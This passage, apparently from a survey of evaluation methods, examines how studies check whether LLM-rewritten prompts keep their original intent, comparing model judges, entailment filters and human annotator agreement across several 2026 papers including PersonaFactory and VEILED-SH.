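Harm ratings can also differ because readers who agree about a request's intent disagree about what should count as harm. A student summed up "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" as a request for ways to insult someone, and rated it completely harmful. Another reader could accept that summary and still think the request harmless. Researchers who use harm labels as a stand-in for intent will therefore count some disagreements about harm as disagreements about intent.

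These cases call for different remedies, but in checking a rewrite, a judge can ask whether the new wording gives a reader the same grounds for guessing the purpose, without knowing what the original writer's purpose was. If a rewrite of the engineer's prompt leaves out the profession, the judge can see that a clue to the purpose is missing without deciding whether the engineer is real. The same check would apply to reworded messages about self-harm, where a small change can remove the only sign of danger.

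## PersonaFactory: model judges on a million rewritten conversations

Having people check two million rewritten messages would be too expensive, so large collections of rewrites rely on models to judge whether each rewrite keeps the original request. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, built one of these collections and had one model judge it by two standards. The model judged that 96.6% of the rewrites preserved the user's intent, but that only 74.0% made the same request.

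### A new voice for an old request

Chat data written by models tends to sound like one wordy, well-punctuated user, so Doan and colleagues wanted training data that reads more like real people. They generated 743,010 personas, each with a background (such as age, job and country) and a set of typing habits, such as dropping capitals or ending every message with "ok". They matched each existing conversation from WildChat and two collections of synthetic chats to a persona. One of two models, Gemma-4-31B or Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote the user's messages in that persona's voice, and the replies were regenerated. This produced 1,237,976 conversations in 85 languages.

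The rewriter's instructions were to ask for the "EXACT SAME THING", without adding requests or details from the persona's life, or dropping requirements. Software masked quotations, code, web addresses and numbers before the rewrite and restored them afterwards. If one went missing, the model had to try again. Requests that depend on exact wording, such as translations, skipped the rewriter. Rewrites less than half as long as the original were rejected. When a message kept failing these checks, the original was kept. About 6% of the released user messages are unchanged originals.

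These safeguards mostly check for lost content. A missing number triggers a retry, but an extra condition doesn't, and the length check is meant to catch rewrites that are too short. The reported rate of 98.9% for intact numbers doesn't reflect additions either, since a message passes if it keeps all the original numbers, even if it also contains new ones. Additions outnumbered omissions by more than four to one in the drift that got through, which fits this pattern.

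### Two verdicts from one judge

The judge for both standards was MiniMax-M2.5, a model from a different family than the rewriters. For the lenient verdict, it decided whether the rewrite still asked for the same thing. For the strict verdict, it compared each rewritten message with the original and chose one of four labels:

| Strict label | Share | Original request | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|---|---|
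| Same request | 74.0% | How the earthquake affected people in Nepal, and how the country is recovering | Opens with "Grüezi!", mentions having thought about the earthquake, and asks for the same information |
| Added content | 18.5% | Free or inexpensive things for tourists to do in Genk | Rules out museums, asks for places few people know, and wants a photo as proof of any café |
| Dropped content | 4.1% | A LEGO story in exactly three paragraphs, without the word "depression" | Asks for the three paragraphs but doesn't mention the banned word |
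| Scope change | 3.5% | A poem about dark matter, black holes, stars and our place in the universe | Compares the poem to a phone-repair video and leaves out our place in the universe |

The dropped-content rewrite is invented. (The real rewrite of the LEGO request kept its conditions, but got the label "added content" for an instruction to leave out extra fluff and an aside about students' essays.)

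All four rewrites keep the main request, whether that is to hear about Nepal, visit Genk cheaply, read a LEGO story or read a poem about space. If that's the standard, 96.6% is believable, and it is close to the 97.2% Doan and colleagues report when they ask only whether the core request survived. But a list of museums would be a good answer to the original question about Genk and a bad answer to the rewrite. In the terms used earlier, the lenient verdict is roughly about the action wanted, and the strict one is closer to being about which answers are acceptable.

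The official criteria don't fully explain the gap, though, because the lenient standard also ruled out new tasks and invented content. The judge still passed 91.5% of the messages it flagged under the strict standard, so its verdicts conflicted on about 24% of all messages. If the 96.6% holds for all the labelled messages, kappa between the two sets of verdicts is only about 0.1. Giving the judge a separate label for additions seems to have worked much better than telling it to reject them, which fits the earlier evidence that narrow questions get better answers than broad ones.

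Which verdict matters depends on what the rewrites are for. In training data, an added condition does little harm if the reply takes it into account, and here the replies were written for the new wording. Doan and colleagues retrained a model on only the conversations in which every user message was labeled "same request", and none of their results changed. The same drift would be serious in a test of consistency, because the test would penalize a model for correctly giving different answers to the two Genk requests.

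A test built on whole conversations would lose even more of them. Many of these conversations have two or three user messages, so if drift affected each message independently, only about 58% of conversations would have none. The true share is probably higher, because drifted messages are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

### Do strict judges agree with each other?

A second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, labelled 4,903 of the messages by the strict standard. Its kappa with MiniMax was 0.59 on the four labels and 0.63 on whether the request had drifted. If both judges used the labels about as often as MiniMax did in the whole collection, they gave the same four-way label to 83% of the messages and agreed on whether the request had drifted in 86%. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether there was any drift, and few were about the kind. When one judge flagged a message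 as drifted, the other did too about 73% of the time.

Borderline cases are easy to find. In one conversation, the user plans to bake a pecan and cardamom pie and jokingly asks whether it counts as an asset on the ledger. The rewrite, in the voice of a recruiter at a financial technology company, calls it a fintech version of grandmother's pie with performance targets for flavour. An outside judge labelled the rewrite three times, choosing "same request" twice and "added content" once. Both labels are reasonable, because the added description changes the joke but not what the user wants to know.

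Two people also labelled 100 messages without seeing the persona or the judge's label. Their kappa with each other on whether a message kept the same request or drifted was 0.60. The judge's kappa was also 0.60 with one of them, but 0.41 with the other. With only 100 messages, each kappa could easily be off by 0.15 or more, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.41 may be due to chance.

In nine cases the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, and the judge was stricter in eight of them. Doan and colleagues conclude that their drift rates are, if anything, too high. That may be right, but nine cases are very few, and both annotators co-wrote the paper. Still, they weren't especially lenient. One of them found drift in 34 of the 100 messages, but noted that the original was unclear in five of those. One original read only "Prepositions of place", which doesn't show what the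 user wanted, so nobody can show that a rewrite preserved it.

Separate volunteers with AI expertise rated how well rewrites in their own languages preserved the meaning. The median rating was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 89 ratings were a 1 or 2, and at least five of those came from the only Greek rater. The meaning may therefore drift this badly more often than the lenient judge's 3.4% failure rate suggests, at least in some languages.

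### Four judges with different thresholds

In another check, four models gave lenient verdicts on the same 100 rewrites. The rewrites came from an experiment without masking or retries, so a smaller share kept the original intent than in the released collection. MiniMax and Gemma each passed 68, GLM-4.7-Flash passed 83, and Ministral passed 93.

| Judges of intent | Same verdict | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
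| Gemma and MiniMax | 94% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GLM and MiniMax | 83% | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Gemma and GLM | 79% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| GLM and Ministral | 88% | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Gemma and Ministral | 73% | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Ministral and MiniMax | 73% | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The same models also judged whether each rewrite had adopted the persona's style. The kappas for these style judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 and shouldn't be quoted as agreement on intent.

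The pass rates show that the judging was not near-random, despite a kappa of 0.22. Ministral rejected only seven rewrites, and Gemma rejected six of those plus 26 others. The same pattern holds for Ministral and MiniMax. The stricter judges also rejected nearly every rewrite that the lenient judges rejected, so the models seem to detect much the same differences and disagree mainly about how large a difference must be to justify rejection.

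This makes it fairly safe to compare two sets of rewrites, because the better set will probably look better to every judge. Pass rates are less reliable, because the rate for the same 100 rewrites is 68% or 93%, depending on which model judges whether they preserve intent.

Ministral was not only a lenient judge but also the least faithful rewriter. In the experiment that supplied these rewrites, about 38% of Ministral's preserved intent, compared with 77% of Gemma's. Even with no persona to imitate, Ministral added content to 8.9% of messages, while Gemma added none. A team that used Ministral both to rewrite messages and to check them would have given a poor dataset a high score.

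These differences in threshold seem to be less visible when the question is looser. Three judges compared 2,000 rewrites in 64 languages with the English originals. Depending on the judge, 95.9% to 96.6% of the rewrites were marked as keeping the core request, and 61.5% to 78.0% as making exactly the same request.

### What the prompts ask

Other studies word the question to their judges differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested whether 13 models answer factual and mathematical questions consistently when the wording changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to judge them. The judge had to decide, with a single yes or no, whether the two questions could be "used interchangeably in the same context", "without adding/removing constraints", and whether they "carry the same assumptions" and can be answered the same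 way.

These phrases imply different criteria. The ticket-holder at the airport could use either of her questions, so the pair is interchangeable when judged by the action wanted. The pair fails when judged by acceptable answers, because the two questions can't be answered the same way. "The same assumptions" is closer to literal meaning. A "no" from the judge doesn't show which criterion the pair failed.

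The ambiguity matters less for most of these benchmark questions, because each has a short correct answer and it mainly matters whether the rewrite has the same one. A request for a poem or a travel plan has no such answer, which is probably one reason PersonaFactory's strict judge found so much more drift.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, ask GPT-5.2 for "semantically equivalent" paraphrases, then filter them with a model that checks equivalence. Strictly, "semantically equivalent" means having the same literal meaning, though Huang and colleagues describe their aim as preserving intent, constraints, entities and requirements. They can be a little loose about equivalence because they use the rewrites to rank models against each other. Both models in a comparison answer the same wording, so the comparison is fair even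 if a rewrite slightly changes the intended question.

None of these prompts includes a question about the user's further purpose. If a rewrite omits that the user is a civil engineer, a judge told to look for lost constraints may or may not count the profession as one.

The effect of a single phrase was already visible in 2024. Michail and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, about the same sentence pairs in three ways, and its errors changed a great deal:

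| The prompt asks whether the sentences are … | Errors on Microsoft's pairs | Errors on 338 very similar pairs | Known paraphrases rejected | Known non-paraphrases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 23.6% | 56.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 45.9% | 37.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| "expressing the same content" | 37.5% | 41.7% | 35.3% | 1.6% |

The last column averages five datasets. No wording was best for both Microsoft's loose labels and the stricter labels that Michail and colleagues had given the 338 pairs. The wording "paraphrases" made the model accept more pairs, which suited the loose labels, while "semantically equivalent" made it accept fewer, which suited the stricter ones.

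People had accepted only 32% of the 338 pairs, so a judge that rejected every pair would have done better than the model did with any of the three prompts. Another model, trained on a well-known paraphrase dataset, erred in the opposite direction, accepting 47% of pairs that raters had scored 3 or lower for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. Current models are far better, but PersonaFactory's results suggest that the wording of the question still matters.

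### Checking entailment in both directions

Besides the judge, Faghih and colleagues used an older and much smaller model, trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. They kept a paraphrase only if it scored at least 0.75 in both directions, which is close to the test for literal meaning from the first section. A rewrite that turns "resorts in Goa" into "beach resorts in Goa" should fail because nothing in the original implies a beach. A rewrite that drops the engineer's profession should fail in the other direction, because the original no longer follows from it.

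The filter is useful because it works differently from the judge and is built to detect additions that a lenient judge misses. But models of this kind are trained mainly on statements, so it's unclear what a score of 0.75 between two questions means. Small but important changes can also pass the threshold.

Even a perfect filter would miss differences outside literal meaning. "Can you tell me" and "are you able to tell me" would surely pass as equivalent, although the bank clerks in Clark's study responded to them differently. A polite question rewritten as a demand might also pass.

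The filter also rejects good rewrites. It would reject "Turn on the air conditioning" as a version of "My office is really hot", along with many of the pairs that Kovatchev's crowd workers accepted as paraphrases. It would also reject many of PersonaFactory's better rewrites, since a greeting or an aside about one's grandmother doesn't follow from the original. A test that uses the filter can therefore include only fairly close paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues accept this and describe the inconsistency they found as a lower bound.

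### How well do model judges match people?

Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs from *Same Question, Different Answers* and agreed with the pipeline (the judge plus the entailment filter) on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study with separate models for writing and judging, reports 96.9% to 98.0% agreement on 1,072 pairs. The two results probably aren't independent, because the three benchmarks used in both studies have identical numbers of pairs, and two of them also have identical percentages.

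The later study notes that this is agreement between people and the pipeline, not between annotators. Each of its 1,072 pairs was judged by only one of the five annotators, so we can't tell how often two of them would have agreed. The pipeline had already accepted all of these pairs, so a figure of 97% means that annotators objected to about three accepted pairs in a hundred. That's a good result, and probably the one that matters most to someone using the data. But it doesn't show that the pipeline can tell good paraphrases from bad ones, because nobody checked the rejected pairs. Kappa can't show this either, because it is zero whenever one judge says "yes" every time, however often the other agrees.

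The pipelines seem to reject a lot of good paraphrases. On grade-school maths problems, Faghih and colleagues tried requiring a second judge to agree with GPT-4.1-mini. Using GPT-5 as the second judge cut the average number of paraphrases per problem from 8.44 to 7.30, and using GPT-5.4-mini cut it almost in half, to 4.37. People had agreed with the original pipeline on 92% of the maths pairs, so most of the paraphrases GPT-5.4-mini removed must have been acceptable to them.

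Stricter filtering still changed some of the results. One of their measures is how often a model's answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer across all the wordings. On the maths problems, this rate was 2.7% for GPT-4.1-mini with the original filter and 1.4% when GPT-5 also had to approve the paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while for GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 13%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter. That's true of the general pattern, but for the most accurate models, as much as half of the apparent inconsistency may have come from bad paraphrases. (Some of the drop could also come from having fewer paraphrases and a slightly different set of problems.)

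Measured agreement between model judges and people is much lower on harder material. The strict judge's kappas of 0.60 and 0.41 in PersonaFactory are similar to those Ferrao and colleagues found for their model judge on risky prompts. In both studies, the people didn't agree very well with each other either. Model judges seem to match people closely on short factual questions, where people would presumably agree anyway, but only moderately on harder material, where a human judgment would be most useful.

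### When the judges share a mistake

A second model judge helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the rewrites that have drifted from the original intent. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 4%. If they miss the same ones, they will both miss 20%, and the second judge catches nothing new even though the agreement score is high. Models learn from much the same text, and often from each other's output, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

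PersonaFactory includes a test that shows how this can happen, on a question with a known answer. Four models judged whether each message came from a person or was one of the rewrites. Each model called between 83% and 89% of the rewrites human, so any two of them must have given the same wrong answer on at least two thirds of the rewrites. Their overall accuracy was between 50.5% and 57.4%, hardly better than guessing. The test had only 68 messages, and judging who wrote a message isn't the same as judging what it asks for, but a team that looked only at how often the models agreed would have been badly misled.

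The kappa of 0.86 between Gemma and MiniMax has the same limitation. It shows that the two models agree closely on which requests have the same intent, but not that the users who wrote the original messages would agree with them. Those users can't be asked, and the personas who supposedly sent the rewrites don't exist.

A researcher can test a judge by taking rewrites that people have accepted, removing a deadline from some and adding a condition to others, and counting how many of the changes the judge catches. A judge that misses these changes shouldn't be trusted with a million conversations. A good score wouldn't prove much, though, because natural changes are probably harder to spot than deliberate ones.

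## Scientific claims, grading instructions and self-harm messages: three human checks of rewrites

Most tests that use rewrites are much smaller than PersonaFactory, so people can check a fair share of the rewrites by hand. Three studies from October 2026 did this, one with claims from scientific papers, one with instructions for grading AI answers, and one with messages about distress and self-harm.

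### Four researchers and 282 scientific claims

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested whether rewording a scientific claim changes a model's verdict on whether a table or figure supports it. Another model rewrote the claims, for example to sound more cautious or to impress reviewers, or inserted a single word such as "approximately" or "notably". Because the claims are statements, a rewrite should be compared with the original by its literal meaning.

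Four of the paper's authors, all language-technology researchers, checked a sample of rewrites for whether the factual meaning had stayed the same. They saw both versions side by side with the changed words highlighted, but didn't know which kind of rewrite they were looking at. If they couldn't decide, they were to imagine checking both versions against evidence, and to answer "no" if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this rule, "approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better", but calling the method "fantastic" doesn't change the factual meaning.

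The annotators found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of 391 judgments. The rate ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for those that added one decorative word. But one annotator saw a change in meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They judged partly different claims, which may explain some of the gap, but if each made about a hundred judgments, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

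Two annotators judged 109 of the claims, and their agreement had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.25. The published percentages imply that both accepted 79 of these rewrites, both rejected 7, and they disagreed on 23. When one annotator saw a change, the other also saw one 38% of the time. The drift rate for these claims is 6% if counting a rewrite as drift requires both annotators to reject it, and 28% if it requires only one.

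Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of "changed" labels, and point to an AC1 of 0.71. They conclude that the annotators agree changes are uncommon but disagree about which claims have changed. This overstates their agreement on how common changes are, since one annotator marked about one claim in 21 as changed and another marked one in three. If those two had judged the same claims at those rates, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.18, even if the one who marked more changes had included every claim the other marked.

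The guidelines may have caused some of this. They give "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as an example of phrases with the same meaning. But the imagined-evidence test gives the opposite answer, because a method that wins nine comparisons out of ten arguably outperforms its rival but doesn't consistently outperform it. An annotator who followed the examples would have been more lenient than one who followed the test.

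The figures for cautious rewrites also make them look somewhat better than they are. Before the annotators saw the rewrites, Wu and colleagues removed any with a hedge just before a number or comparison, which were 26% of the cautious rewrites and 23% of those with a single hedging word added. The main results include these removed rewrites.

In those results, accuracy changed little for most of the 11 models tested, and Wu and colleagues call the models robust to changes of style. However, cautious rewrites made all 11 more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted. Some of that shift may be the right response to a changed claim, because a hedged claim is easier to support. Wu and colleagues recognise this, and found that the shift persisted in the filtered set for the one model they checked. But even in that set, the annotators saw changes in 22% of the cautious rewrites.

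Drift can also make a claim harder to support. One rewrite changed a statement that a model "excelled" at writing to say that it "attains peak performance". A verifying model accepted the original in nine of ten runs and rejected the rewrite in all ten.

### Agreeing that two instructions differ

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a model write four new versions of each set of instructions for grading answers, then tested whether model judges' verdicts stayed the same. Three annotators rated whether each pair of versions required the same evaluation task, meaning whether both requested the same action.

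The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 and an alpha of 0.81. But their average rating was only 76 out of 100, where 0 is the lowest possible rating and 100 the highest. Subasic and colleagues don't say what scale the annotators used, but on a scale from 1 to 5 the average would be about 4.

When discussing their study's limits, Subasic and colleagues cite the kappa of 0.78 as evidence that the versions are equivalent. But kappa measures how closely raters agree, and they can agree that two texts are not quite equivalent. If all three raters gave the top rating to half the pairs and the middle rating to the other half, the average would be 75 out of 100 and kappa would be a perfect 1, even though they judged half the pairs to be only partly equivalent.

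If anything, the high kappa is evidence against equivalence. If every pair had deserved the top rating, the ratings would hardly have varied, and kappa would have been close to zero or impossible to calculate. A kappa of 0.78 with an average of 76 means that the annotators agreed that some pairs were less alike than others.

They may have noticed that the grading criteria changed. One original instruction lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity among the factors for the judge to consider. One new version lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, while another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A clear, well-pitched but false answer could do well under the second new version and badly under the first. In another set, "interesting" becomes "captivating and interesting", which is a higher standard.

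The judges' verdicts varied a lot between versions of the instructions. When Subasic and colleagues ran the same instruction five times, agreement between runs (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.89. Across the five versions it averaged 0.40, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.24. Agreement was 0.28 for the general-quality instructions, whose criteria changed between versions, and 0.69 for the instructions on whether an answer was grounded in the evidence, whose versions are much more alike.

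This looks like the effect of drift, but it could also be because quality is harder to judge than grounding, or because the judges scored it from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5. The rankings don't fit the drift explanation. When Subasic and colleagues used the judges to rank four models, rewording the quality instructions never changed the order on one set of dialogues and rarely changed it on another. Rewording the factual correctness instructions changed rank positions in 43% of comparisons, even though those versions are close paraphrases.

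The best evidence that the judges were oversensitive is that ten freelancers graded answers using the same imperfect versions and had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.80. The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and alpha for the same ratings was only 0.63. Subasic and colleagues recommend using several versions of an instruction and taking the majority verdict. This seems sensible even if the versions aren't exactly equivalent, though the result would then be partly a compromise between different criteria.

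### When a rewrite changes how serious a message is

In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) built a test of how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. They started from online posts, mostly from Singapore. They kept some as forum posts and had models rewrite the rest as opening messages to a counselling chatbot, web searches or answers on an intake form.

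The intent labels in this test take severity into account. They run from harmless figures of speech through general distress to self-injury and suicidal intent, and the last two have graded levels. A rewrite that makes vague unhappiness sound like an emergency, or plays down a crisis, can change the label even if it keeps the topic and every stated fact. It also changes which answers are acceptable, since a reply that suits someone who is exhausted could be dangerously inadequate for someone at immediate risk.

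Two of the study's authors compared rewrites with the source posts, without knowing which model had written each rewrite. Each reviewed 180 rewrites, including 90 that both reviewed. For severity, they judged whether the rewrite kept the emotional intensity and risk of the original, allowing for the guardedness that suits the new setting. That allowance makes severity hard to judge. People write less in a search box than on a forum, so a reviewer has to decide whether a missing sign of danger reflects ordinary reticence or a failure to keep the original's severity.

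The human reviewers' labels gave an estimate that 10.1% of rewrites failed to preserve severity, with a plausible range of 6.3% to 14.4%. Kappa between the reviewers was 0.315. In earlier automated checks, the model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had found severity failures in only 2.0% to 4.0% of the rewrites by the three models chosen as rewriters. Tan and colleagues had excluded any rewriter that failed more than 5% of the time, so by the human estimate the three chosen models, taken together, would have exceeded that limit. Tan and colleagues had also refined the judge over five rounds to reduce false alarms, which may have made it miss real changes.

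But part of the gap exists because a rewrite seen by both reviewers failed if either of them objected. If we assume that the reviewers were equally strict and ignore the weighting of the sample, we can estimate from the published figures that each rejected about 8% of the rewrites, and that both rejected the same 3%. That 3% is close to the model judge's figure, so a team that required both reviewers to object would have concluded that the automated check was working well.

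As with PersonaFactory's training data, drift does less harm here than it might, because the scoring labels describe the rewritten message, not the original post. Tan and colleagues fitted automated evaluators to six practitioners' labels and scored five AI systems by how well their replies matched each evaluator's recommendations. The same GPT 5.6 Terra replies fully matched the recommendations between 64.8% and 90.5% of the time, depending on which peer supporter's labels the evaluator was fitted to. The main conclusion, that scores depend heavily on whose recommendations are used, doesn't require the rewrites to be faithful.

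### Rewriters who knew the answer

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested systems that decide whether to look something up before answering a question. Twelve volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, produced two rewrites of each of 600 questions. To keep the meaning from drifting, the volunteers saw the correct answer to each question and had to make sure it would still fit the rewrites.

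This lets the rewriter check a rewrite against acceptable answers, so nobody has to guess the asker's purpose. A volunteer who misreads an ambiguous question will often notice, because the answer doesn't fit that reading.

But one answer can fit many questions. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" both have the answer "Paris". The instructions also allowed volunteers to leave out or add information. In one pair, the original asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, and the rewrite asks which director was born first, so the answer changes from a film to a person. The test counts a response as correct if it contains the expected answer, so it would mark a system wrong for correctly answering the rewrite with only the director's name.

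The rewrites are also less realistic, because someone who already knows the answer may word a question differently from someone who needs it. Jang and colleagues say the rewrites shouldn't be treated as what users would type first.

The rewrites changed whether the model looked something up in as many as 55% of cases. With one method and a small model, accuracy on a set of multi-step questions fell from 41.0% for the originals to 23.8% for the human rewrites. Jang and colleagues describe the versions as semantically identical, but their instructions didn't require this. The human rewrites were much shorter, so missing information may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

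In the study's reported human check, two co-authors inspected 100 of the rewrites made by software. One passed 96% and the other 98%. These pass rates don't show whether the co-authors could recognise a bad rewrite. Their agreement could have ranged from a kappa of about −0.03, if they rejected entirely different rewrites, to 0.66, if one person's two rejections were among the other's four.

### Why the checks agree to such different degrees

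A check from November 2026 has what looks like the best result. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three researchers judged whether rewritten instructions for an AI agent set the same task as the originals. They could see which object each instruction referred to. The majority approved 324 of 328 rewrites (98.8%), and all three approved 289 (88.1%). We can put this beside the October studies by asking how often a second judge confirmed a change that the first had seen:

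| What people compared | Judges | Kappa | If one saw a change, how often another did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 4 authors | 0.25 | 38% |
| Self-harm messages | 2 authors | 0.32 | roughly 37% |
| Agent instructions | 3 researchers | 0.05 to 0.22 | 9% to 26% |
| Grading instructions | 3 annotators | 0.78 | – |

The figures for agent instructions are ranges because the published totals don't show whether two researchers or all three voted against the four rejected rewrites. The figure for self-harm messages relies on the same assumptions as the estimate above, and the last cell is empty because those annotators gave graded ratings.

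A narrow question about the task probably helps by leaving fewer doubtful cases. But it doesn't seem to make people agree about the doubtful cases that remain, since a researcher who objected to an agent instruction was usually the only one who did. Some of those objections may have been slips. The grading instructions have a high kappa at least partly because the pairs varied in how alike they were, so the high kappa doesn't show that those annotators were better judges.

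Highlighting the differences also seems to matter less than one might expect. The annotators of scientific claims saw every changed word highlighted, while the reviewers of self-harm messages compared posts with rewrites in another format, where nearly every word could differ. Yet a second judge confirmed a change about equally often in both checks. The judges probably noticed the same differences but disagreed about how much a difference had to matter to count, as the annotators of news interviews seem to have done.

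Experts differ in their thresholds too. In Tan and colleagues' study, six practitioners labelled the same 30 messages. The three clinicians agreed well on whether a message showed suicidal intent (AC1 of 0.90), though AC1 tends to be high for rare labels. They agreed much less on whether it showed general distress (0.25), where a slight change in tone would be most likely to alter the label. Their instructions said that there was no right answer and that disagreement was expected, so they had little reason to try to match each other.

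Using authors as annotators creates a conflict of interest, because a high pass rate makes their test look better. The authors who checked the claims and the self-harm messages still reported plenty of drift. But authors have usually discussed what the study means by "preserved", so outsiders might agree even less, as with the Finnish paraphrase corpus. The check of the agent instructions used two precautions that take almost no effort. The researchers who did it didn't know which answer would favour the benchmark, and they finished before anyone had tested a model on it.

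Teams can also try to set the threshold for a change of meaning in advance. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave native speakers a list of changes that always count, including a flipped negation, a different number, a reversed comparison and a change in how certain or necessary something is. This list would probably have settled the dispute over "consistently" and "arguably". A list of harmful changes should also be easier to apply than the list of harmless ones that Dolan and Brockett tried, because one match is enough to decide a case. But the last item on the paper's list covers any other omission, weakening or addition "that alters the claim", so judges still have to apply their own thresholds there.

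Since no list can cover everything, a team should have all its judges label the same few dozen rewrites before they divide up the rest, and should publish each judge's rejection rate. It should also report two counts of drift, the rewrites that at least one judge rejected and those that all of them rejected. Of the 282 scientific claims, 173 had only one judge each. Judges' rejection rates ranged from 4.7% to 32.7%, so whether one of those rewrites passed may have depended more on who read it than on its content.

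## A test of intent comprehension, and what disagreement does to its scores

When judges can't agree on which rewrites change a request's intent, some of those rewrites stay in the test, and a model that responds correctly to the change loses points. Kunievsky and Evans's study of whether language models understand what users want, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a good case for working out how much this matters, because it includes the full table from its human check of the rewrites.

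### Same intent, same spread of answers

They define a model as understanding intent if it produces the same distribution of responses to two prompts with the same intent, and different distributions when the intents differ. They compare distributions because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If someone asks a model 25 times how many calories an hour's walk burns, it might answer 200 on some attempts and 300 on others. A rewording of that question should produce the same mix of answers, and a question about running should produce a different mix.

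The answers don't have to be correct. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 will give outdated answers about 2023, but it can still pass if those answers stay the same however the user words the question.

The strict definition is hard to apply because "three" and "3" would count as different responses to "How much is 1+2?" Kunievsky and Evans therefore add a version in which an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and gives each response a value, such as the number it contains. A model passes if prompts that the evaluator judges to have the same intent produce the same distribution of values. Another version allows small differences.

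Any mistake the evaluator makes about intent therefore becomes an error in the model's score. The model's own answers can't be used to judge intent instead. One remark in the paper comes close to suggesting they can, by treating prompts as having the same intent if the model reliably responds to them with the same mix of answers. By that rule, no model could be inconsistent, since any two prompts it answered differently would have different intents. The experiment avoids this circularity by fixing the intents before any model answers.

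The different-intent condition has a smaller problem. One test question asks how much energy an adult uses in an hour of an activity, such as typing or reading. A well-informed model should give almost the same answer for both, but the test rewards models for giving different answers.

### Three sources of variation

Since no model meets either condition perfectly, Kunievsky and Evans measure how nearly it does so. They take all of a model's numerical answers to one question and split the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into three shares that add up to 1:

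- The intent share is the variation between the average answers for different intents, such as walking and running.
- The wording share is the variation between the average answers to different wordings of the same intent.
- The remainder is the variation between repeated answers to exactly the same prompt.

A model that understands intent should have a high intent share and a wording share near zero. The right size for the remainder depends on the question, since "What is 1+1?" leaves no room for variation and a rough estimate leaves plenty. The paper gives three contrasting examples:

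| Question | Model | Intent | Wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a main bridge per hour, at various times | Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Average daily waiting time, in various situations | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Hours a month that a city's social planning department spends on various activities | Gemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The small Llama model gave much the same scattered guesses whatever the time of day. The larger one clearly distinguished waiting for a bus from waiting for a parcel. Gemma estimated the time spent on event coordination at around 40 hours for some wordings, 60 to 80 for others, and often over 100 for still others.

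Two summary figures combine the shares. The first, which the paper calls the meaningful variability share (MVS), is the intent share divided by the sum of the intent and wording shares. For Llama 70B's waiting times, it is 0.76 / 0.90, or 0.84. The second, the intent comprehension index, is the harmonic mean of MVS and the intent share. For the same waiting times, the index is 0.80. It is high only if a model's answers vary a lot with intent and little with wording. Llama 3B's index for the bicycle question is 0.06.

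### 1,200 wordings and 1.8 million answers

GPT-4.1 wrote questions about transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question asks for a rough numerical estimate and has one blank. Filling the blank with 12 different words or phrases gives 12 intents, where intent means the answer wanted. The main text mentions 24 questions, but an appendix gives 24 for each of the five areas, which fits the number of answers. With 120 questions, 12 intents, 10 wordings and 25 attempts, each model should have given 360,000 answers, and the average was 354,499.

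To produce the wordings, GPT-4.1 translated each question into one language, then another, and then back into English. At least one of the languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, whose structures are very different from English. GPT-4.1 also checked the results by answering two yes-or-no questions: whether the sentences conveyed "the same meaning and intent", and whether they kept the same speaker or subject. A program then compared numerical representations of the meanings of 500 paraphrases of each question and chose the 10 that were furthest apart.

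That last step makes the test more varied, but it probably also increases drift, because a paraphrase that has changed the request is likely to be further from the others than one that hasn't. If only 2% of the 500 paraphrases had drifted, those ten would be enough to fill the whole final set.

Some of the original questions are also hard to understand. One asks for the average number of meals per household "prepared using" a blank, which is filled with values such as "weekdays" and "busy days". Nobody can confidently judge whether a paraphrase preserves the intent of a question this unclear.

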